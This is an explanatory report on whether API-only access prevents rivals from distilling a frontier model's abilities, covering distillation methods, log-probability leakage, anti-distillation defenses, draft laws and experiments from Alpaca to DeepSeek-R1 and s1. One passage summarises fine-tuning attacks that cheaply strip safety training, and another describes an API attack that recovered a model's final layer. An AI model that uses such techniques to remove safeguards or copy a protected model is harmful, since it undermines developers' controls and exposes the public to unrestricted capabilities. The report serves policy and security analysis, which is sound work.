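# Whether API-only access can prevent capability transfer through distillation

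## What an API hides, and the case that it keeps ability in

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Developers of the strongest AI models sell access this way. A customer's software sends text to the developer's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. Under this arrangement, called API-only access, the customer never receives the model's weights, the very large file of learned numbers that makes up the model. In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer puts that file online for anyone to download.

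An API hides a model's weights but gives users its answers. A rival can collect those answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused several Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. How well API-only access protects a model's abilities therefore depends on how much ability a rival can gain from the answers, and on whether the developer can keep them from people who would train on them.

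OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for putting its GPT-3 model behind an API: sales would pay for research, few smaller firms could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off people who misused it. None of these reasons was to stop rivals from copying the model by training on its outputs. Shevlane (2022) made a broader case for the approach, calling it structured access and proposing that developers treat AI software as a tool people use at arm's length, as well as information to share. Shevlane separated controls on use (who may ask the model for what) from controls on modification and reproduction, and saw query quotas as one guard against users who would train a copy on the outputs.

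### Weights, tokens and training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 or more, comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights determine these probabilities. The Chinese developer Z.AI designed its unreleased GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

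Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce $-\log p(\text{actual next token})$, a penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the same penalty on a much smaller set of chosen examples, each a request paired with a good answer, until the model produces similar answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a test suite, another model or some other grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. Another company's model can help with both fine-tuning and RL. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation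 attacks* (2026) describes rivals who collected responses from its model Claude to train their own models on directly, and others who had Claude write RL tasks or grade attempts.

### What a user sees, and what a holder of the weights can do

An API customer sees the model's answer. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the token it chose and to a few likely alternatives. Many recent models write a reasoning trace, their intermediate working, before they answer, but the customer usually sees a summary of it at most. Companies typically obscure the full trace, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a paper from an industry body of large AI developers. OpenAI calls its own traces "protected reasoning", and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a trace can reveal information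 the final answer leaves out and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

The customer also never sees the complete set of probabilities, or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. A company that distils its own model can train the student on both, the Frontier Model Forum notes, while an outsider can train it only on text.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a spectrum of model access, from models that developers use only internally, through hosted apps such as the image generator Midjourney, to plain API access, API access with fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. Fine-tuning through an API is an odd intermediate case because customers can change the model's behavior without having its weights.

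Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. OpenAI (2024) gives an example of what the developer loses. Together with Microsoft, the company had detected and shut out state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, those groups could have hosted the models themselves without using OpenAI's servers. A developer also cannot rescind access to weights it has published, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in its report on open weights.

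The holder can also alter the model to remove its safeguards, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes experiments in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred examples. Zhan and colleagues did much the same to a closed model through its fine-tuning API, so the weakness is not limited to open weights, but the provider of a closed model can still withdraw the service. Researchers have tried to build open-weight models that resist such tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the earlier volume, describes work that reversed these protections with fewer than 100 training examples.

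According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, whose flaws are harder to find from outside because the provider monitors what users do.

### Three things "prevent" could mean

All of that concerns the weights, but a rival doesn't need them if its own model can do the same work. The harder question is whether API-only access prevents the *ability* from being copied. People who argue about this often use "prevent" in different senses without saying so.

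- In the strict sense, nobody can reproduce the ability from the model's answers, however many they collect and however much they spend.
- In the middle sense, reproduction is possible but costs about as much as building the ability from scratch, so copying brings no discount.
- In the weak sense, reproduction may even be cheap, but rivals arrive too late for it to matter.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million and a year giving its model a new skill. If a rival ever gets the skill from the model's answers, at any price, strict prevention has failed. If the rival does it for $50 million, the middle kind has failed too, even if the work takes two years. If the rival spends the full $500 million but finishes in three months, the middle kind holds and the weak kind fails, unless three months was all the delay the developer needed.

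What counts as "too late" depends on the purpose. For a company, the deadline may be the release of its next model. For a government worried about AI-assisted hacking, it may be the date by which hospitals and power companies have patched their systems. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, relying only on the weak sense. It expected today's frontier abilities to spread widely eventually, but valued early warning because it gives defenders time to prepare, much as security researchers hold back news of a software flaw until there is a fix.

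Recent claims of success rest on different measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence, that the data distillers harvest from Claude has fallen by around 90 to 99 percent. Estimating the resulting cost or delay for distillers requires knowing how much ability they gain from a given amount of data. The Business Times reports a more direct sign of delay. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not, and one person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous person's account of one model. In the same month, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of two to three trillion parameters.

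### The case in five premises

No single author sets out the whole argument that API-only access is a barrier to copying. The version below is drawn from what developers and agencies say and do.

1. Answers carry too little to rebuild what the weights can do.
2. Whatever carries the most can be withheld or spoiled without hurting customers.
3. Developers can confine access to people who will not train on the answers.
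4. They can prove violations and punish them.
5. Rivals would not get there as fast on their own.

Simple arithmetic supports part of the first premise. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can convey at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100,000), so a thousand-token answer conveys at most about two kilobytes, and ten million such answers about 20 gigabytes. Real text conveys far less, since most tokens are easy to guess from the ones before. The model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4 has 750 billion weights, which would fill 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so nobody could recover them from those answers. But the premise also claims that the answers can't convey what a student needs to match the teacher's ability. The arithmetic doesn't establish that, because a student already has pretraining of its own.

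If that were strictly true, the argument would not need its next three premises. The companies that spend money on fighting distillation evidently act on a milder version, that one answer carries little and a distiller therefore needs a great many. The Frontier Model Forum ties the student's abilities partly to the number of outputs the distiller can get and partly to the computing power available for training on them. The milder version needs the other premises. The second concerns making each answer less useful to a student, the third concerns limiting how many answers the wrong people can collect, and the fourth concerns deterring the people who get past those limits.

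Hidden reasoning traces are the main example of withholding. Spoiling outputs is newer. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers", which is the second premise almost word for word. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI told developers to make subtle changes to the responses they give to suspected distillers.

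OpenAI restricted access to its API from the start. In 2020 it admitted only approved customers and reviewed every application before it went live. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and in February it announced tighter identity checks and software that looks for the traffic patterns of distillation. The same announcement is an example of the fourth premise, because in it Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation, citing technical records of their requests, and said they had broken its terms of service.

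The first four premises, if they hold, show that distillation does not work or is not worth doing. They leave open whether a rival without distillation would reach the same ability by its own research a few months later, which the fifth premise must rule out. If a rival would, a developer could block every distiller and still gain almost no lead. The three agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and credit it with much shorter timelines and lower spending. OpenAI's 2024 prediction points the other way, because it rested on better algorithms and wider access to computing power, neither of which requires copying an American model.

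### Who relies on the case, and for what

Companies that keep their best models closed are the main ones relying on API-only access to protect their models' abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI are the usual examples, while Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face have favoured open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The closed developers have an obvious commercial interest, but their public argument is mostly about safety. A provider protects its model partly by training refusals into the weights and partly by monitoring use and banning accounts. A student model built by another company gets none of that monitoring, and Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to keep the refusals. If that company then publishes the student's weights, anyone who downloads them has full control over a model with abilities that the original developer had restricted. In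 its October post, Anthropic names biology and cybersecurity as the areas where it expects the harm.

Governments have also come to rely on this argument, sometimes implicitly. In August 2026 Tech Brew reported on a White House framework for testing the hacking abilities of new models before release. The framework covers only state-of-the-art closed models. Tech Brew guessed that one reason was that a safety review means little for weights that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. But reviewing only closed models protects the public only to the extent that their abilities stay inside them, which is what the five premises are supposed to show.

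Export controls depend on it more directly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that put the weights of certain advanced closed models under export control alongside advanced chips. According to *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, it would have been the first such control on weights. The new administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Washington has since tried controlling particular models, and in June 2026 it put export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on the 30th that the Commerce Department had lifted them after a national security review. Chips remain the main target. In November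 2026 BIS (2026) extended the chip rules to remote use of advanced hardware in third countries, which Chinese companies had used to reach Nvidia processors without importing them. The Business Times reported that Moonshot AI, one of the laboratories Anthropic accused, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether.

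Chip controls are meant to preserve an American lead by making it expensive for rivals to train strong models. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls because a rival that can get much of the result from an API needs fewer chips. The company adds that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, so tighter chip rules also limit the copying. It also argues that observers who do not know about distillation see Chinese models catching up and wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. That reading depends on the fifth premise. If the Chinese laboratories made most of their progress through their own research, their catching up is evidence against the controls.

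## What counts as distillation

The meaning of "distillation" has changed, which affects how much of the Chinese laboratories' progress can be attributed to it. Toner (2026), who leads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, traced the term in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* to a method that Google researchers published in 2015 for image and speech recognition. According to Toner, it now often just means having one model write training data for another. The word also covers the grading and task-writing that Anthropic reported. These uses need different kinds of access, so a safeguard that stops one may not stop another.

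### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes training a small model, the student, to reproduce a large model's output probabilities, so that the result takes less computation to run. An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, while these probabilities, called soft labels, also show how likely the large model rates each wrong answer. In the paper's example, a network given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it assigns "carrot". Training on soft labels therefore teaches the student which things resemble each other.

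Such small numbers have almost no effect on training, so the three researchers enlarged them. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$. It then turns the logits into probabilities, and dividing them by a number $T$, called the temperature, evens the probabilities out:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At the normal setting, $T = 1$, suppose the teacher gives the BMW a probability of about 0.999 of being a BMW, one in a thousand of being a garbage truck and one in a million of being a carrot. At $T = 5$ these become roughly 76, 19 and 5 percent, and the student can learn from all three. It trains at the same temperature to minimize

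$$L = T^2 \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(T)\big) = T^2 \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)\,\log\frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}(T)}{p_i^{\text{student}}(T)}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Hinton and his coauthors wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from KL only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so training gives the same result. The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of the adjustments that soft labels produce, which fall roughly as $1/T^2$. Without it, raising the temperature would weaken the teacher's influence relative to the ordinary loss on correct answers that developers often add.

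"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. In another experiment, the student trained on images that included no 3s. After a correction for its bias against 3s, it recognized 98.6 percent of those in the test. It could have learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities of being a 3 that the teacher gave to other digits.

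Soft-label distillation needs the teacher's probability for every possible answer. For a language model, that means a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute all of these probabilities.

### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the idea to machine translation. Besides matching the teacher's probabilities word by word, they tried having the teacher translate each sentence and training the student on the finished translations. For a single answer the loss is

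$$L = -\log p^{\text{student}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad \text{answer} \sim p^{\text{teacher}}$$

where the second part means that the teacher generated the answer. This is the ordinary penalty of supervised fine-tuning, with a model's answers in place of human ones, and it needs nothing but text.

Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable translation, whereas an API usually samples its answers at random. They mentioned random sampling as an alternative. In translation from English to German, students that learned from text beat students that learned from word-by-word probabilities, and from Thai to English the two did about equally well. This was despite the fact that, in one language pair, the most probable translation accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability. The teacher and students did the same narrow task, and the students trained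 on the teacher's translations of a whole training set, which was four million sentences for German. The experiments did not test whether sampled answers can transfer broader abilities between general-purpose models.

### What log-probabilities give away

Suppose that a teacher has a probability of 0.1 of beginning its answer to a certain prompt with "However". If the API reports that token's log-probability, one request returns $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.303$, and the customer knows the figure exactly. If the API returns only text, the customer has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how many answers begin that way. After $n$ requests, the standard error of the estimate is

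$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{n}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which falls to 0.01 at $n = 900$. The customer pays for 900 answers to learn what one log-probability would have shown, and has still learned about only one token at one point in one text. Rarer tokens cost far more. An estimate that is equally good in proportion, with a standard error of a tenth of the true value, takes about 100,000 requests for a token with probability 0.001, and about 100 million for a one-in-a-million token. When a teacher is very confident, Hinton and colleagues argued, much of what it has learned is in exactly these tiny probabilities.

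A student doesn't need to know the probabilities that precisely, though. Each sampled token pushes it in a direction that is right on average, and much of the noise cancels out over millions of examples. Measuring one probability takes the 900 requests, but a student that learns from text never has to measure it. So withholding log-probabilities makes each answer less informative, but a student can still train on the text.

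Log-probabilities can also reveal something about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that the outputs don't determine. This took under $20 in API fees. They also learned that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide, which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed. The attack works because the final layer expands a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the scores reflect that layer's shape. Log-probabilities, combined with another common API setting, made the attack about ten times cheaper.

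OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and found no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted. A rival that wants the model's abilities would gain more from the model's answers than from that layer.

Log-probabilities were widely available in early commercial APIs. Many providers have since restricted them because of extraction risks, and few deployed models return them now, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*. Most customers want only the text, so providers could restrict log-probabilities with fairly little loss, but they could not withhold the text without closing the business.

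### Graders, task writers and cleaners

A teacher model can also help a student that never imitates its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to judge the student's attempts during RL. Some answers are easy to check, such as 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a capable model to check that another model has converted a whole codebase to a new programming language with every interconnected feature intact. A developer whose own model can't do this reliably has a reason to use a rival's.

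A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, while a single token of text can carry up to 17. If the student writes a thousand long solutions and the teacher passes 60 of them, the rival training the student has received at most a thousand bits, about 125 bytes, and now knows which of its model's methods work. The student learns only from solutions it wrote itself. Bounds on how much information leaves the API are therefore a poor measure of how useful grading is. Grading also needs only a final judgment, so an API that hides its model's reasoning can still serve as a grader.

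The Frontier Model Forum describes a variant in which the developer trains a separate model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the student's, and rewards the student when the discriminator mistakes its responses for the teacher's. This requires the teacher's responses, but the teacher doesn't have to evaluate the student's. In other methods, the teacher writes tasks that the student solves on its own, or cleans the student's training data by removing duplicates and errors. CNAS counts cleaning as distillation too. This is a very broad use of the term, because the student may never see text the teacher wrote, but the teacher's judgment still determines what the student learns from.

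### Theft, compression and web text

Stealing a model means copying the file that holds its weights. Toner estimates that this file runs to several terabytes for today's leading models, and a thief who gets it has the whole model at once, without a research team or a training run. Distillation produces a different model, which may differ in design and size and needs its own pretraining. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip some phases of development, but says it can't steal a model wholesale. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between copying a model for accuracy, meaning equal performance on some set of tasks, and for fidelity, meaning nearly the same output on every input. A distiller usually wants accuracy and would welcome a student that beat its teacher.

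Legislators sometimes confuse distillation with obtaining a model's weights or architecture. The *BLADE Act*, a bill that four U.S. senators introduced in August 2026, lists weights and architectures among the things that foreign companies acquire through "model extraction attacks", although distillation yields neither.

A company that compresses its own model may use the same technique as someone who distils it without permission. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same with its models. The Frontier Model Forum also counts distillation as authorized when an open model has a permissive license. Toner adds that academics commonly distil companies' models for research, and that most people consider this legitimate as long as nobody builds a commercial competitor.

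People post chatbot answers across the public web, so any developer that trains on recent web pages trains on some output from rival models, even without meaning to. This makes it harder to prove that a developer distilled another model, but it has little in common with a distillation campaign, because the developer chose neither the teacher model nor the questions. A developer that searched the web for one model's answers and deliberately trained on them would be distilling that model, even if it never opened an account with the model's provider.

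To fit these cases, distillation can be defined as deliberately using a particular teacher's outputs to train a student, whether as answers to imitate, tasks to attempt, grades to learn from or filters on the student's data. It is unauthorized if done without permission.

### Three hard cases

**Distillation through an open-weight model.** Suppose Company A distils a closed American model without permission and publishes the weights, and Company B then distils A's model under a license that allows it. B has clearly distilled A's model, but it is less clear whether B has also distilled the American one, because B never saw that model's answers but may have gained some of its abilities through A. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer.

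On a plain reading, the Senate bill would not cover B, because it protects only closed-source models and B did not bypass anyone's controls. That seems right as a judgment of B's conduct, but it leaves out a route by which the ability spread. This route matters a great deal to the case for API-only access, because the American developer could catch every later distiller and still have no way to stop B.

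**Purchased chat logs.** A developer buys records of other people's conversations with a rival's model, perhaps from a service that resells access to it, and fine-tunes its own model on them. This is sequence-level distillation, since the training loss is the same whoever wrote the prompts. The law could easily miss it. The U.S. House bill *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, as introduced in April 2026, defines an attack as unauthorized extraction "where such querying" evades controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on outputs. The buyer has not queried the model, and the people who did may only have been using it for ordinary tasks.

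The Senate text uses "extraction" where the House text uses "querying", which makes it easier to argue that acquiring the logs to train on them is itself the attack. A court would still have to decide whether a buyer who never accepted the developer's terms can violate them.

Using a competitor's coding assistant to write the software that trains your own model isn't distillation, because none of the assistant's output serves as a training example, task or grade, though it may speed up the work considerably. It becomes distillation if that code is later added to the training data, or if the assistant writes the test suites that decide rewards in RL.

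Both bills cover extraction meant to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model, and "develop" is broad enough to include ordinary programming help if the provider's terms forbid it. Both would also let officials infer a user's purpose from the volume of requests, their concentration on one ability and their timing relative to another model's development, all of which a busy engineering team at an AI company would also show.

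Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado (2026) objects in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* to this reliance on terms of service in the House bill, because the terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much conduct that poses little security risk. Maldonado proposes that Congress instead target intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would exempt the engineers, as long as they used honest accounts, but it would also exempt a company that registered under its own name, openly broke the terms and trained on millions of answers until the provider noticed.

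## Copying a model's style and copying its abilities

The case for API-only access rests on the assumption that a model's answers contain too little information to reproduce its abilities. Researchers tested a version of this in 2023, when fine-tuning a small open model on a chatbot's answers became cheap enough for a student project. The assumption looked plainly false in the first results, but mostly true after closer testing a few weeks later. Results from models trained on other models' reasoning traces have since reopened the question.

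### The cheap imitators of 2023

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights that Meta had recently released, on 52,000 instructions and answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated these examples from 175 that people had written. The API calls cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test requests were mostly everyday ones, such as drafting emails and social media posts, and Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

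Later that month the Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a website. Training cost about $300, and the team didn't have to query ChatGPT for training data. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92 percent of ChatGPT's total score. The team called this test "fun and non-scientific" and warned that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and that GPT-4 was not very good at grading mathematics or code.

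Many people in the industry argued that closed weights protected very little if a few hundred dollars could buy a model nine-tenths as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from the web. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better.

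The researchers then gave the students standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming. More imitation data improved scores little on any of the tests and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31, the 7-billion-weight model fell from 17 before imitation to 10 after it, and the 13-billion-weight model fell from 20 to 15.

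The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time and the most heavily trained student 81 percent, about as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The students also adopted its confident tone. Asked about a technique in reinforcement learning, one student wrote a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or time to check could easily miss such errors.

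Part of the drop in Natural Questions scores is probably an artifact of the scoring. The benchmark credits only exact matches with the expected short answer, which penalizes a model newly trained to chat, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected a mismatch of this kind. They also trained students on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark, and these students scored 22 and 27, well above where they started. Because 6,000 pairs can include only a small fraction of the facts such a test might cover, the students probably gained more from practice at giving short factual answers than from new facts.

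That fits the paper's view that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and fine-tuning mostly trains it to use them. Starting from a larger base model (the pretrained model that a distiller fine-tunes) helped far more than adding imitation data. Imitators were therefore little threat to a company with a much stronger pretrained model, but a considerable one to a company whose advantage came from fine-tuning data on top of a widely available base.

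The students also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text the more they trained on its answers. This is a partial counterexample to Anthropic's expectation that a distilled student will lose its teacher's refusals. But a distiller that asked only about mathematics and code would collect few refusals for the student to copy.

### Students that learned from reasoning traces

The student models of 2023 mostly trained on a teacher's finished replies. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, also produce a reasoning trace that students can train on if the developer shows it. OpenAI hid o1's traces, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with the traces fully visible, and had already distilled R1 into smaller models.

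In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated by its R1 model. It used only supervised fine-tuning, although it expected that adding RL afterwards would raise the scores substantially. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it needed no one's permission, though R1 itself may have benefited from other companies' outputs. The table gives some of the results as percentages of problems solved. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

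| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
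| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Though the strongest models of late 2026 far exceed all of these scores, the comparison with 2023 still matters because these students improved on hard problems with checkable answers, where a confident tone doesn't raise the score. Even the student with 1.5 billion weights beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics and in its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It did far worse than GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and on science questions, which require more knowledge.

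Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large gain from far less data in *s1*. They collected reasoning traces and answers to 59,029 questions from a Google Gemini model whose API then returned its reasoning, and picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent on AIME 2024 and from 49.0 to 56.6 percent on GPQA. By the researchers' grading, only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer.

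They then raised the student's AIME score to 56.7, close to the teacher's 60.0, without using any more data. Whenever the student was about to end its reasoning, their software appended the word "Wait" and made it continue. The test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so this added two correct answers, compared with seven from the fine-tuning.

### What the student takes from a trace

The s1 result looks strange because the training data were so small compared with the student model. If the thousand traces averaged 5,000 tokens, then at 17 bits a token they carried at most about 11 megabytes, while the student's weights take up 32 gigabytes at one byte each. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the ability to reason was "already present" from pretraining and that fine-tuning only activated it. This is the same view of fine-tuning as in 2023, but the s1 student had much more ability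 to activate. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues also report a notable gain in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that this explanation is incomplete. The company also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen by RL for more than 10,000 steps, with rewards for correct answers and no teacher. It scored 47.0 on AIME, close to what 1,000 traces had produced in s1. That seems to be roughly what either method could draw out of a Qwen model of that size. The student trained on 800,000 R1 samples scored 72.6. Those traces either drew out much more of the ability the model already had or added new ability.

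A reasoning trace may teach a student model procedures that a finished answer leaves out, such as how to split a problem into parts, check an intermediate result and abandon an approach that isn't working. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one that learned by RL alone. The distilled model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", revisited earlier steps and tried alternatives, while the RL model almost never used such words. Students can get worse when they train on answers without the working. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers alone, and its score on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent. They caution that the original model seemed to have been tuned for that benchmark, so its starting score was unusually high.

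Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, think much of the gain from training on reasoning traces comes from copying their form. They collected R1 traces for about 18,000 questions and had GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, write imitation traces for the same questions. They told it to restate the problem, explore, verify and conclude, and to signal each change of direction with phrases like "Wait" or "What if". Students with 3, 8 and 32 billion weights learned nearly as much from the imitations as from the real traces, and on some tests just as much. Even students trained on traces built to end in a wrong answer did much better than before training.

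The researchers use "style" broadly, to include the length of a trace and how often it backtracks. The instructions given to GPT-4o asked for actual checking as well as the vocabulary of checking, and in the main comparison the researchers discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. A defender of the procedure account could therefore say that GPT-4o had simply written down the procedure.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, come closer to separating the effect of a trace's words from the effect of its steps. Like Lippmann and Yang, they found that wrong answers and corrupted digits did limited harm. When they shuffled or deleted steps, students gained less and sometimes got worse. A shuffled trace still contains every "wait", so vocabulary alone can't explain the gains. This suggests that students learn some kind of procedure,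 though apparently they can learn it from incorrect calculations.

Distilled students may copy a teacher's reasoning style without fully learning its abilities. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* looks at 14 models and finds that teachers reason for longer on problems that people find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. Their distilled students copy the length of the reasoning but lose much of that relationship. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues note that small fine-tuned models are brittle when the input is altered, and argue that these models rely more on imitating format than on understanding mathematics. The students' benchmark gains still stand, but both findings are reasons to test students on altered problems before crediting them with the teacher's ability.

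### An experiment that would separate the accounts

These accounts address two different questions. One is whether the student learns from the steps in a trace or from its surface form. The other is whether training added a new ability or drew out one the student already had. Both could have mixed answers, since copying the form might be what draws out an existing ability.

The missing experiment would test whether students learn a reasoning procedure or only copy its form. It would train copies of one student on the same questions with two kinds of altered reasoning trace. The first kind would keep every real check and change of approach but remove phrases such as "let me verify". The second would keep the phrases but make each check empty, so that "let me verify" always led straight to "yes, that's right". If students improve only with the first kind, they are learning a procedure, but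 if they improve as much with the second, they are copying a form that helps, perhaps just by making them write for longer. The test problems should include familiar ones with the numbers and wording changed.

In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) altered the style of a teacher's responses while leaving the answers largely correct, and students learned less from them. But two of the four styles insert digressions or false starts, so the experiment changed the steps as well as the wording.

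To tell drawing out from adding, start with the student before any distillation and have it attempt each hard problem many times. Suppose it succeeds on a given try with probability $p$. The chance that it fails all $n$ tries is

$$(1-p)^n$$

When a student model has a $p = 0.01$ chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that every try fails falls below 1 percent after 459 tries, so repeated sampling will almost certainly reveal even a rare ability. If the student fails 10,000 times in a row, $p$ is very probably below 0.0003. A distilled copy that then solves the same problem half the time has gained an ability that nobody could have got from the original student by sampling more. If the original did succeed occasionally, distillation has made an existing ability reliable, which is valuable but different from adding a new one.

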